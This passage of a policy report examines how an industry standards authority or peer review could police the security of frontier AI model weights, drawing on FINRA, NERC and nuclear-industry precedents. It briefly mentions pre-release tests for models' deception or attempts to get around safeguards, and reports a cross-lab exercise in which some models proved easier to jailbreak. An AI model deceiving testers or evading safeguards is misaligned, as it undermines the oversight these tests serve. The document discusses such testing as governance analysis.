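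At first, these developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the situation became serious enough.

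Hassabis's proposal mentions corporate security only in a list of good practices. Frontier Labs would "be encouraged" to maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key personnel, publish details of their models and fund safety research. He did not propose inspecting networks or buildings, and only the model tests would later change from voluntary to compulsory. A developer's security would therefore not affect whether its models passed.

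The timing would also suit tests of models better than tests of companies. A review that begins 30 days before release is early enough to keep a dangerous model from customers. But a thief can steal the weights at any time from the start of training, and a developer may use a model internally for months before it plans a release. If the standards body received copies of the weights instead of access through an interface, its own computers would become another target.

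Other proposals from the same summer came closer to addressing company security. Anthropic's framework for federal law includes security requirements for model weights and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, under federal supervision. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release. Its reviews could cover how companies protect model weights. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "independent" and "voluntary", so a developer could presumably decline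 one.

Thomas had proposed a supervised body for AI in April, and *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, considered how to design one. Under the administration's own plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, the SEC would have overseen the new body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA for AI?*. Claims Journal (2026) noted that the plan's funding, its model assessments and the SEC's exact role remained unclear.

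### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The federal plan stalled over the summer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed new AI rules, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. The Chinese journalist 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

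The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

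The most detailed accounts of the plan date from late September, when the working group was still discussing who should lead the authority and had not yet approached some of the people on its list. SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. The group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for all of it.

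Two of SAFA's reported functions could apply to a company's defences. According to the Chinese news site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), SAFA would turn developers' voluntary commitments on safety and security into practical standards, and it would qualify auditors of laboratories as well as of models. A standard on weight security could require a threat-led test every three years, as EU law does for large banks, or it could require much less. An auditor normally checks whether a company has the controls that a standard lists, such as a limit on who can access the stored weights, while a red team tests whether it can get past those controls.

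Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's powers over developers that failed to meet its standards had not been set out. Its membership was also undecided. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models crossed a threshold that SAFA would define.

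Without a law behind it, SAFA could have only the powers that its members granted by contract. These could be substantial, since members could agree to admit a red team, accept decisions about repairs and pay a penalty for breaking the agreement. But each company would have to sign before knowing whose weaknesses the first tests would expose, and each could probably leave later. SAFA's small size would also make it harder to expel members. FINRA can expel one of its thousands of brokers without being weakened, but if SAFA expelled one of its three founders, it would lose a third of the companies that created it and perhaps a third of its income.

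### The supporters' case and the critics' case

Hassabis's idea quickly attracted support from people who often disagree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn considered it politically shrewd because the administration had ruled out licensing and the developers would pay for it.

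Thomas's more substantial argument is that rivals want one another examined. Any rule costs some developers more than others, so some member will usually benefit from strict enforcement. The argument fits the security of model weights fairly well. A developer that has already spent heavily on protecting its weights would like its competitors to bear the same cost, and would be safer if they did. Thomas also expects a strong board to provide independence. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, but could not dismiss the directors of a private nonprofit.

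Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs research at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system. But he asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. The case for compulsory testing is stronger for company tests than for model tests, because outsiders can study a released model without the developer's consent. If a company declines a threat-led test, there may be no other evidence of how it would have done.

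Two days before OpenAI confirmed its plans, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to 李, some people in the industry also feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers with no part in writing the standards.

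The charge is strongest where an authority controls access to a market. Large developers could write a release test that suited their own methods and delayed smaller rivals. A threat-led test gives them less control over competitors as long as its results affect only repairs. It would still cost a small company a larger share of its income, and a requirement that every member withstand the best state hackers could ruin a developer with a few hundred employees. The authority could reduce this problem by tying its requirements to the capability of the model at risk. For developers that publish their weights, a test of weight security would matter mainly before release. Agreements among competitors also raise questions of competition law, whatever their motive.

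FINRA's own record gives a third reason for doubt. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers that fund it, and whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low and says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

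The consultancy SLCG, which advises law firms in securities cases, tried to measure this leniency. FINRA had gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", which warns investors away. SLCG searched public records of complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. FINRA applied it to none in the first year. Kahn describes these findings but quotes no reply from FINRA.

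Under its rule on restricted firms, FINRA first reviews a firm that meets the numerical criteria and gives it one chance to reduce its staff so that it no longer meets them. FINRA could therefore have made some of the 13 firms change without ever applying the label. SLCG also works for one side in the disputes that such labels would influence. The comparison is thus weak evidence that FINRA ignored 13 dangerous firms, but it does show that outsiders find it hard to tell whether FINRA corrected firms privately or did nothing. This would be even harder in AI, where the authority would have good reason to keep every weakness secret.

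Bennett's point about fines applies more directly. Suppose an eight-week delay would cost the developer in the invented case $400 million. A $10 million fine, large by the standards of most industries, would not persuade its managers to accept the delay. The authority would need to impose a much larger penalty or stop the company from doing something it values.

### Why an industry body tends to enforce laxly

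The economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty offered a general explanation for such leniency in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005). In their model, customers entrust money to agents such as brokers, who can lie about how the investments turned out. An industry body decides how often to investigate the agents and how heavily to punish liars. The agents then compete for customers by offering them contracts.

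The self-regulatory body in the model serves its members, the agents, who earn more when it investigates rarely. If investigations are frequent, customers can rely on them to keep agents honest, and competition drives down what agents earn. The contract has to make honesty worthwhile when investigations are rare, so agents keep a larger share of the returns. No agent could get this advantage alone, because a competitor would offer better terms, but the body's control over enforcement gives the agents a form of market power as a group.

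DeMarzo and colleagues then added to their model a government that can investigate on the customers' behalf. The self-regulatory body then investigates more often, but only enough that the government has no reason to step in. The threat of government investigation therefore raises enforcement even if the government never investigates anyone.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a similar threat could work in AI. Suppose that each threat-led test and the repairs that follow cost a developer $30 million. A theft of the weights would cost the developer $1 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $10 billion. Each further test in a given period finds less than the one before.

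| Test | Fall in the chance of theft | Value to the developer | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 percentage points | $40 million | $400 million |
| Second | 2 points | $20 million | $200 million |
| Third | 1 point | $10 million | $100 million |
| Fourth | 0.5 points | $5 million | $50 million |
| Fifth | 0.25 points | $2.5 million | $25 million |

If the authority considers only the benefit to the tested developer, it will require one test, because a second would cost $30 million and save the developer only $20 million. Four tests would be worth their cost if the authority counted the benefits to everyone.

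Now suppose the government could order a further test, at a total cost of $150 million because the government is slower and less expert than the industry. It would do so after one industry test, when another would be worth $200 million to everyone combined, but not after two, when another would be worth only $100 million. If the members would rather arrange the second test themselves than undergo a government one, their authority will require exactly two. A more capable government, able to run a test for $60 million, would lead the authority to require three, but not four.

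In the original model, members profit because customers must leave them more money, whereas in this example they save money because others bear most of the harm from a theft. The government's threat works in much the same way in both, but other assumptions of the model fit AI less well.

The first concern is that the body serves its members' interests. FINRA's majority of public governors is meant to prevent this, and Thomas recommends that independent governors on an AI board outnumber those from industry by two or three. Nobody has reported how SAFA would divide its seats. The three founding companies are designing it themselves, so until they publish rules that say otherwise, it seems reasonable to assume that it will serve its members.

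The model also assumes that members share an interest in weak enforcement, which is only partly true of frontier developers. Suppose that a theft from one developer would cost each of five others $200 million. The members' combined loss would then be $2 billion. A second test would be worth $40 million to the group, so their authority would have reason to require it even without a government threat. A third would be worth $20 million, which is still less than it would cost. The model's prediction therefore still holds when rivalry is included, but in a milder form.

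Customers in the model know how strict enforcement is and choose their contracts accordingly. Many people whom stolen weights could harm are not customers of any developer. They have no contract to renegotiate and would not know how many tests the authority had ordered. Developers would therefore face less market pressure than the brokers in the model.

In addition, an investigation in the model can establish whether an agent lied, whereas a threat-led test finds some weaknesses and misses others. A lenient authority could keep the number of tests high but make each one easier, for example by excluding contractors or giving the red team too little time. The government would see that tests were taking place but might not notice that they had become easier.

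Finally, the government must be able and willing to act. The clash with Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the US government can intervene quickly when officials are alarmed. But Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", the draft order failed, and the White House asked the companies to go first. The government's interventions also concerned model releases, so developers have little reason to fear that the same officials will inspect their weight storage. The threat is somewhat firmer in Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. In the US, at least, the model predicts that SAFA would enforce security standards rather weakly.

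Thomas similarly concludes that an industry body, left alone, best serves its own interests by writing one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stopping. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency set a deadline for a rule on a given subject, and impose its own if the body's response were inadequate. If that power covered security tests, SAFA would have a specific reason to write a serious standard for them.

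### The electricity precedent

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the closest existing example of an industry body that polices security. Google named it alongside FINRA as a model for its proposed FARO. NERC, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), writes and enforces rules for the companies that run the high-voltage grid.

NERC's rules were once voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the rules. Congress passed a law in 2005 that made such rules enforceable, and FERC approved NERC's first compulsory cybersecurity standards in 2008. The electricity industry made the transition that Bengio wants for AI, but only after a disaster that everyone could see. A theft of model weights might not prompt legislators to act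 in the same way, because neither the thief nor the victim has a reason to announce it.

The cybersecurity standards include rules on who may enter control rooms, how companies manage access to their computers, and how quickly they assess software patches. Regional organisations carry out most audits for NERC. A company that has broken a rule must plan and complete a fix, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations and withheld its name to avoid helping attackers.

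NERC's standards need approval from FERC, which may send them back. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard that addresses "a specific matter", though Thomas points out that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. The SEC has more power over FINRA because it can rewrite FINRA's rules itself. Even so, NERC shows that an industry-funded body can write detailed security rules and punish companies for breaking them if the law gives it authority.

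NERC does not provide a precedent for threat-led testing. Its auditors compare a company's records and practices with written requirements. The standards also call for regular vulnerability assessments, but a company can carry out many of these on paper and never has to imitate a patient attacker whom the defenders do not expect. A utility could pass every audit and still have an unforeseen route into its control systems that no rule covers.

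NERC also runs the electricity industry's sharing center, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). This role can conflict with enforcing the industry's rules. Suppose a utility discovers an intruder who got in through a server it should have repaired two months earlier. An immediate warning with technical details would help other utilities, but those details would also show that the utility had broken a rule. If the center's staff could pass the details to NERC's auditors, the utility's lawyers would probably remove the most useful part of the report or advise against sending it.

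NERC therefore separates the center from its enforcement work. The center's staff do not audit members, and information that a utility shares voluntarily does not go to the people who could penalise it. Auditors who find the neglected server during their own inspection can still treat it as a violation. Because NERC also has to enforce its rules, the center can promise little more than that sharing won't make matters worse for the utility.

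The arrangement works only if members trust it. Both sides of the wall belong to the same corporation and answer to the same board, and a utility cannot observe what staff from the two sides discuss in private. A new AI authority would have no track record to reassure its members. It would be simpler for SAFA to leave information sharing to the Frontier Model Forum, which already has the legal agreements, and handle enforcement itself.

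Complete separation would cut SAFA's testers off from the Forum's intelligence, so information could instead flow one way, from the Forum to SAFA. The Forum could give the testers a general report describing attackers' methods without identifying the companies that had seen them. SAFA would send back no test results that named a company, and its enforcement staff would have no right to ask who had contributed to the report. With only a handful of developers, removing names might not be enough to hide the contributors. If the report described an attack on an unusual type of computing cluster, for example, the testers could easily guess whose it was.

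In the invented case, the third rival found an intruder in its network but stayed silent because its lawyers worried about customers. The lawyers would have a second, better reason for silence if the body asking for the information could also fine the company or order an eight-week repair. Without a credible wall between enforcement and information-gathering, a strong enforcer could leave the testers with even less intelligence than the Forum would have obtained.

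### What an authority could order in the invented case

The red team has shown that an intruder with a contractor's account could reach the weights of the developer's best model. The proposals differ on whether anyone could require the test and on what could happen after the managers objected to an eight-week delay.

Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body could only encourage the developer to improve its security during the voluntary phase. In the compulsory phase it could keep a model off the American market, but it would assess the model's abilities and behaviour, which don't depend on how securely the weights are stored. The developer could therefore pass and release the model with the route still open. If the body made security a condition of approval, the managers would take the finding more seriously, since delaying a release might cost more than delaying training. But withholding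 approval would not protect the weights, which would stay exposed until someone rebuilt the access to their storage.

SAFA could go further if its members agreed to let it. It could publish a standard prohibiting any single outside account from leading to the weights, and an accredited auditor could report that the developer did not meet it. SAFA could then ask for a repair plan. If the managers refused, its options would depend on the contract. It might be able to announce that the company no longer complied, which could worry customers and insurers, but announcing this too early would also show attackers where to look. It could threaten expulsion, but the company would know how much the other members stood to lose by expelling it.

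A body with legal powers and a federal supervisor, like the one Thomas proposes, could require both the test and the repair if its rules covered corporate security. Most disputes would go through a settlement process. The developer might agree to cut off contractors' access at once and rebuild the system over several months, with a second test at the end. If it refused, it could contest the order before the authority's board, then the supervising agency and finally a federal court. That could take much longer than the eight weeks in dispute, so the rules would need to allow temporary orders, such as blocking the route from the contractor accounts to the weights while the case continued. The supervisor could reserve fines and suspensions for companies that ignored these orders.

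An authority built like NERC would first ask which rule the developer had broken. If a standard limited contractors to the access their work required, and this contractor had more, the authority could order a repair by a deadline and add a penalty. But each permission along the route might be legitimate. The contractor needed to use a scheduling tool, the tool needed to start jobs on the cluster, and the cluster needed to read the weights. An auditor could approve all three permissions, and the developer would have broken no rule even though the red team had reached the storage.

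The authority could close this gap by basing the duty to repair on the result of the test. Whenever a red team reached the weights from an agreed starting point, the company would have to block the route by a fixed date, whether or not it had broken any other requirement. The managers could still argue that a contractor's account was too generous a starting point, but only while the parties were planning the test, before anyone knew what the repair would cost.

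## Peer review between developers

A standards authority without legal backing has few ways to punish its members, but it can put pressure on them through peer review. Experts from competing companies examine a member's defences, and the member's chief executive has to answer to the other chief executives for the results. American nuclear utilities have reviewed one another this way since the early 1980s, and their plants have become far more reliable. But the utilities also had a regulator that could shut down a plant, an insurer they owned together and a shared fear of another accident, and AI developers lack most of these.

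### The nuclear institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that obeying government rules did not guarantee safety and that the industry must also set and enforce its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. The NRC checks whether a plant complies with the law, while INPO compares it with standards that often go further. Every company operating a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since its founding. There are now 22 members, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a chapter by INPO. Their dues provide most of INPO's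 budget of about $110 million. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and members also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time. It expected another 650 people to join it for short assignments in 2025.

INPO's board consists of its own head and chief executives of member companies, so the people whose plants INPO grades also approve its budget. A council of outsiders advises the board but has no power over it.

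### An evaluation from start to finish

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. For most of INPO's history, evaluations followed a single format and took five or six weeks. A team of about 20 spent the first two weeks studying data from the plant. About a third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. So an experienced operator from Georgia might spend two weeks watching a control-room crew in Ohio do the same job.

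During the two weeks at the plant, the team observed ordinary work and, where possible, major operations such as a reactor start-up. It also watched crews handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists the technical areas evaluators covered, such as maintenance and chemistry, and broader matters such as leadership and safety culture. After the visit, the team took about a week to write its report, and sometimes another week to go through it with INPO's president.

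The utility's chief executive heard the results in person. The report listed strengths and weaknesses, and the team often added informal remarks about problems that might be developing. The plant also received a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The utility had to respond to each weakness with specific commitments, and the next team checked whether it had kept them.

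INPO has since made the process more flexible. Large peer reviews now alternate with smaller visits, whose size depends on the plant's performance, and INPO staff follow data from every plant in between. The process still includes the grade and the meeting with the chief executive.

Members may not pass the reports outside their own companies or use them for competitive advantage. INPO believes that plant staff would otherwise speak less frankly. But staff from the regulator, the NRC, can read reports at the plants, according to StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed safety in the nuclear industry in 2011. If INPO discovers a violation that the utility has not reported, it must make sure the NRC learns of it. The public cannot read the reports. In 1985 a study commissioned by the utilities recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry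 rejected.

### The chief executives' meeting and the insurer

Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them the grade of every site. In about 2010 there were 26 chief executives and 66 sites. Roughly 40 percent of the grades were 1s (the best), 40 to 50 percent were 2s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it right there in the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. No plant had received a 5, which leads to a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

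StoneTurn calls this method "management by embarrassment." A chief executive who hears at the meeting that another company is struggling may also offer to lend it staff.

The grades affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the plant owners set up, covers damage to their plants and losses from interruptions. It charges lower premiums for plants with top INPO grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally strict oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. INPO can also suspend a member, but reported in 2007 that it had never needed to. An AI review body would have to find or create an insurer with similar influence.

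### Rees's explanation

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known explanation of why the utilities accepted all this. After Three Mile Island, another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the utilities, so even a well-run utility had a selfish reason to care about a badly run one. The utilities also hoped to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC, as StoneTurn notes in its summary of the book. The nuclear power blogger Devanney argues that they had a financial reason too, because the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants one another's insurers.

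Rees wrote without INPO's cooperation and obtained its documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility subject to freedom of information law because the federal government owns it. StoneTurn reports his finding that INPO's board rarely overruled its staff, even though the board's members came from the industry. INPO could also bypass a plant's managers and go directly to their chief executive, and it sometimes got managers replaced.

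The industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant generated 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant generated more than 91 percent, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. These are INPO's own figures, and they do not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO rather than to the NRC or to the money utilities earn by keeping plants running. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

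### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

In December 1984, INPO evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO arranged more inspections, met managers at Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, and sent letters setting out its concerns, but the company's response did not satisfy INPO.

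In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, which an industry panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. In 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs, which showed other utilities that INPO's criticism could end careers.

Peer pressure succeeded at Peach Bottom with a great deal of help from the regulator, the NRC. The plant kept running for more than two years after INPO's warning, until the NRC stopped it. By the time the panel gave its verdict, the NRC's order prevented the owner from selling any electricity from the plant until it had satisfied the regulator. That made it expensive to ignore the peers' explanation of what was wrong with the management.

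Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, is the clearest failure. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when it tipped to one side. Around it they found a cavity that went through more than six inches of steel. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the reaction, had leaked through the crack and corroded the vessel. Only a thin steel liner, not designed to withstand the pressure, still held the water in. The audit office of the US Congress ranked this as the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

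NRC inspectors later found that signs of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Since INPO evaluated plants about every two years, its teams had probably visited Davis-Besse at least once in that time without recognising the danger. The NRC also missed it, and had put the plant in its top category shortly before the discovery.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains how so many experts missed the damage. In 1993 the industry and the NRC had considered this kind of damage and agreed that routine inspections would catch a leak long before it became dangerous. They expected the escaping water to turn to steam and leave dry acid crystals, which do little harm to steel. Tests had shown that wet acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC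 knew about the tests. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the plant, the industry and the NRC had failed to learn from earlier leaks.

Peers are less able to notice a mistake they also make. An engineer whose own reactor has deposits like those at Davis-Besse may see nothing unusual in them. INPO later called Davis-Besse a "defining moment", and in 2003 it began sending specialists to look for the kind of corrosion found there. Frontier developers could also share a mistaken belief, such as that a widely used tool for managing computing clusters keeps its users isolated from one another. Reviewers from five companies that rely on the tool would probably accept it at a sixth. A red team could show that they were wrong by breaking that isolation, much as repair work at Davis-Besse exposed a cavity that years of inspections had missed.

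### Whether AI developers are hostages of one another

Developers also have a selfish reason to care about one another's security, since a theft from one can harm them all. But their position differs from the utilities' in several ways.

People notice a reactor accident, but a theft of model weights can stay secret. Even if someone later used a stolen model to help carry out an attack, investigators might not be able to tell where the model came from. The chief executive of an AI developer therefore has less reason than the chief executive of a nuclear utility to expect public anger over a competitor's failure.

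If the theft of a developer's model weights became public, some of its competitors might benefit. A bank that learned its AI supplier's weights had been stolen could move to another supplier. The remaining developers would lose something if the thief became a competitor, but they would also gain customers. By contrast, no other reactor owner gained from the Three Mile Island accident, because frightened people turned against nuclear power as a whole.

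Competition also affects repairs. Most utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they lost nothing when a plant in another state improved. Some now compete, and INPO has survived, which suggests peer review can work despite some rivalry. But electricity is the same product whoever sells it, and knowing how another company runs its reactor doesn't help much in winning its customers. AI developers compete through research ideas, computing power and release dates, and a visiting reviewer might learn about all three.

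INPO's advice could also pay for itself, because a plant with fewer breakdowns sold more electricity. Better protection for weights brings no such regular return. In the invented case, it would delay a training run by eight weeks, and the company would get no benefit if nobody had been about to steal the model.

Reactor owners also have better ways to measure their progress than AI developers do. They can count unplanned shutdowns, failed pumps and workers' radiation doses, and INPO uses such data to spot decline between visits. A developer that has recorded no intrusions may be secure, or it may have failed to notice one. A grade for its security would depend much more on the reviewers' judgement.

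INPO covers every commercial nuclear plant in the country and is backed by a regulator that can close any of them. A review body for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would leave out other capable developers, and no American agency has similar power over how developers store their model weights.

A highly public disaster could bring developers closer to the position of nuclear utilities. If a state stole a model and used it in an attack that killed people, the government might restrict every developer, including those with good security. Each would then have strong reasons to inspect the others. Reactor owners also had little to do with one another before Three Mile Island, so developers' current rivalry does not rule out later cooperation. For now, a theft from one developer could harm the others, but they would take little of the blame.

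### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

OpenAI and Anthropic have already examined each other's work, though only their models. They published the results in August 2025. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes the exercise as the first of its kind between rival laboratories. Anthropic ran its internal safety tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, so the testers had better access than an ordinary customer.

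VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that models that reason before answering, including o3, o4-mini and the Claude 4 models, resisted attempts to get around their restrictions, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. The companies therefore published results unflattering to one of them. This is encouraging, because a common objection to peer review is that competitors will agree to praise each other.

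However, neither company had to reveal much. The models were already on sale, so any customer could have looked for the same weaknesses, and a competitor could study the models' answers without entering a building or a network. A security test of the company itself would expose things customers can't see, such as which employees can reach the weights, which machines store them and what the company is training next. A developer can also withdraw a competitor's special access to a model after an exercise, but the competitor's testers would still know how the developer's network is built.

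The 2025 exercise shows that competitors can agree on a limited test and publish criticism, but it gives little indication of whether they would let each other test their networks, staff or buildings. There is no public record of a later exchange in which developers did so.

### Three ways to organise a review

Peer review between competitors carries four main risks. Reviewers may learn commercial secrets, intentionally or not. Companies may use a review to find and recruit each other's best security staff. They may review each other leniently because each expects to be reviewed in turn. Finally, reviewers may exaggerate a weakness or cause a disruption to delay a competitor's work.

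| Design | Who examines the company | Contact with live systems | What competitors' staff see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | One competitor's security staff | Full covert attack | Everything the attack reaches |
| Documents and interviews | Experts from several competitors | None | Policies, diagrams and staff answers |
| Mixed team | A permanent institute with staff on loan | Covert attack under the institute's control | What the institute allows |

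#### A direct test by a competitor

Suppose security staff from one of the other five companies attack the developer in the hypothetical case. They run a similar computing cluster at their own company and know that the job scheduler often has broad permissions. Starting from the contractor's account, they reach the weight storage in four days. Outside testers who had never worked at a frontier developer might have needed several weeks.

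During the attack, testers from a competing developer see the names of research projects, the number of chips reserved for the next training run and its start date. Even without copying any files, they return to work knowing roughly when their competitor will have a new model. They also spend several days replaying the attack with the developer's defenders, and can tell which of them would be worth hiring.

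The testers then recommend the repair that would delay training by eight weeks. The developer's managers might distrust them because their employer benefits from the delay. In the earlier example, a theft would cost each competitor $200 million, and a first test with its repairs lowered the chance of theft by 4 percentage points, so that protection is worth $8 million to the testers' employer. If the delay would bring the employer $50 million in extra business, it gains about six times as much from the delay as from the protection. This gives the managers a respectable reason to ignore the testers, even though the testers may be honest.

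Leniency becomes the greater danger if the two companies take turns testing each other. The testers know that the other company's staff will test their own employer next year, so both companies could benefit from quietly agreeing to describe serious weaknesses as minor. The developers could instead arrange the tests in a ring, with no company testing the one that tests it. A ring would make it harder for two companies to strike a bargain, but all six would still share an interest in mild reports. Testers would also still see another developer's secrets.

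#### Documents and interviews

A review on paper carries much less risk. The reviewers read the developer's security policies, network diagrams and lists of who can use which system, then interview staff for a week. They don't touch the cluster, so they can't interrupt a training run. The developer can also remove project names and dates from the documents beforehand.

In the invented case, the reviewers would face the same difficulty as an auditor, because each permission between the contractor's account and the weights looks reasonable on its own. A good reviewer might ask what a contractor's account could reach in the worst case. The developer's engineers would answer in good faith that it could not reach the weights.

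Interviews are better than red teaming at uncovering problems that employees already know about. An engineer might mention that the team asked for tighter limits on contractors last spring, and that managers postponed the work until after the next release. A red team could reach the storage without learning this. Reviewers who had heard it could tell the chief executive that staff already knew about the weakness and who had decided to postpone the fix.

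A review of documents alone would not prove that an intruder could get to the weights. The company's managers could call the danger theoretical, and the reviewers, whose own companies grant contractors similar permissions, might well agree. Such a review would be most useful for preparing a live test and for checking afterwards whether the company had done what it promised.

#### A mixed team

The design closest to INPO is a permanent institute that borrows security staff from its members. It could not copy INPO's visits exactly, because utilities know when the evaluators are coming, while European rules require a threat-led attack to stay secret for at least twelve weeks. If several well-known security engineers were away from their jobs for three months, people in such a small field would notice. The institute would do better to use its own staff or outside specialists for the attack, and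 people from competing companies to plan it and assess the results.

Suppose the institute has borrowed an engineer from the third competitor, whose lawyers kept quiet about an intruder. The engineer is not allowed to describe that incident, but when the team chooses its scenarios, the engineer can insist that a contractor's account is a realistic starting point for an attack. Some of what the lawyers withheld from the information-sharing channel therefore still influences the test.

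The engineer becomes even more useful once the red team has reached the storage. The engineer has rebuilt a similar system at their own company, and so knows that the developer could cut contractors off from the scheduling tool within days, add a separate approval for reading the weights, and leave the rest until a gap between training runs. This cuts the delay from eight weeks to three. An outside tester can prove that a route exists but may not know the least disruptive safe way to close it. The engineer's knowledge of how to do so is probably the best argument for involving competitors.

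The risks are smaller than in a direct test because no single competitor controls the findings, but they remain. After two years, the borrowed engineer will return to their employer knowing a lot about several competitors' defences. The institute could choose people who have no part in training models, show them only what they need, and forbid members to hire them for a year after a review, but a strict hiring ban would make the posting less attractive. Leniency is harder to prevent, since an engineer who might one day want a job at the developer under review has reason to soften criticism of its security.

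The institute could then copy INPO's meeting of chief executives, with six people attending instead of 26. Each would expect to hear their own company's grade before long, so they might press the developer to make the repair, or they might accept its excuses in the hope that others would later accept theirs. Five competitors would also learn from a bad grade that the developer's weights were poorly protected, and a leak could help their sales staff or a foreign intelligence service. The institute could withhold the grade until the most dangerous route was closed, but the chief executive would then face no embarrassment in the weeks when that pressure was most needed.

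If the developer's chief executive refuses even the three-week delay, the institute's president can call, write to the company's board and finally tell the other five chief executives. When an executive resisted such pressure at Peach Bottom, the government would not allow the plant to restart. The developer faces no such restriction, so its chief executive can ignore the institute's advice and begin the training run on schedule.

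## Who chooses, pays and accredits the testers

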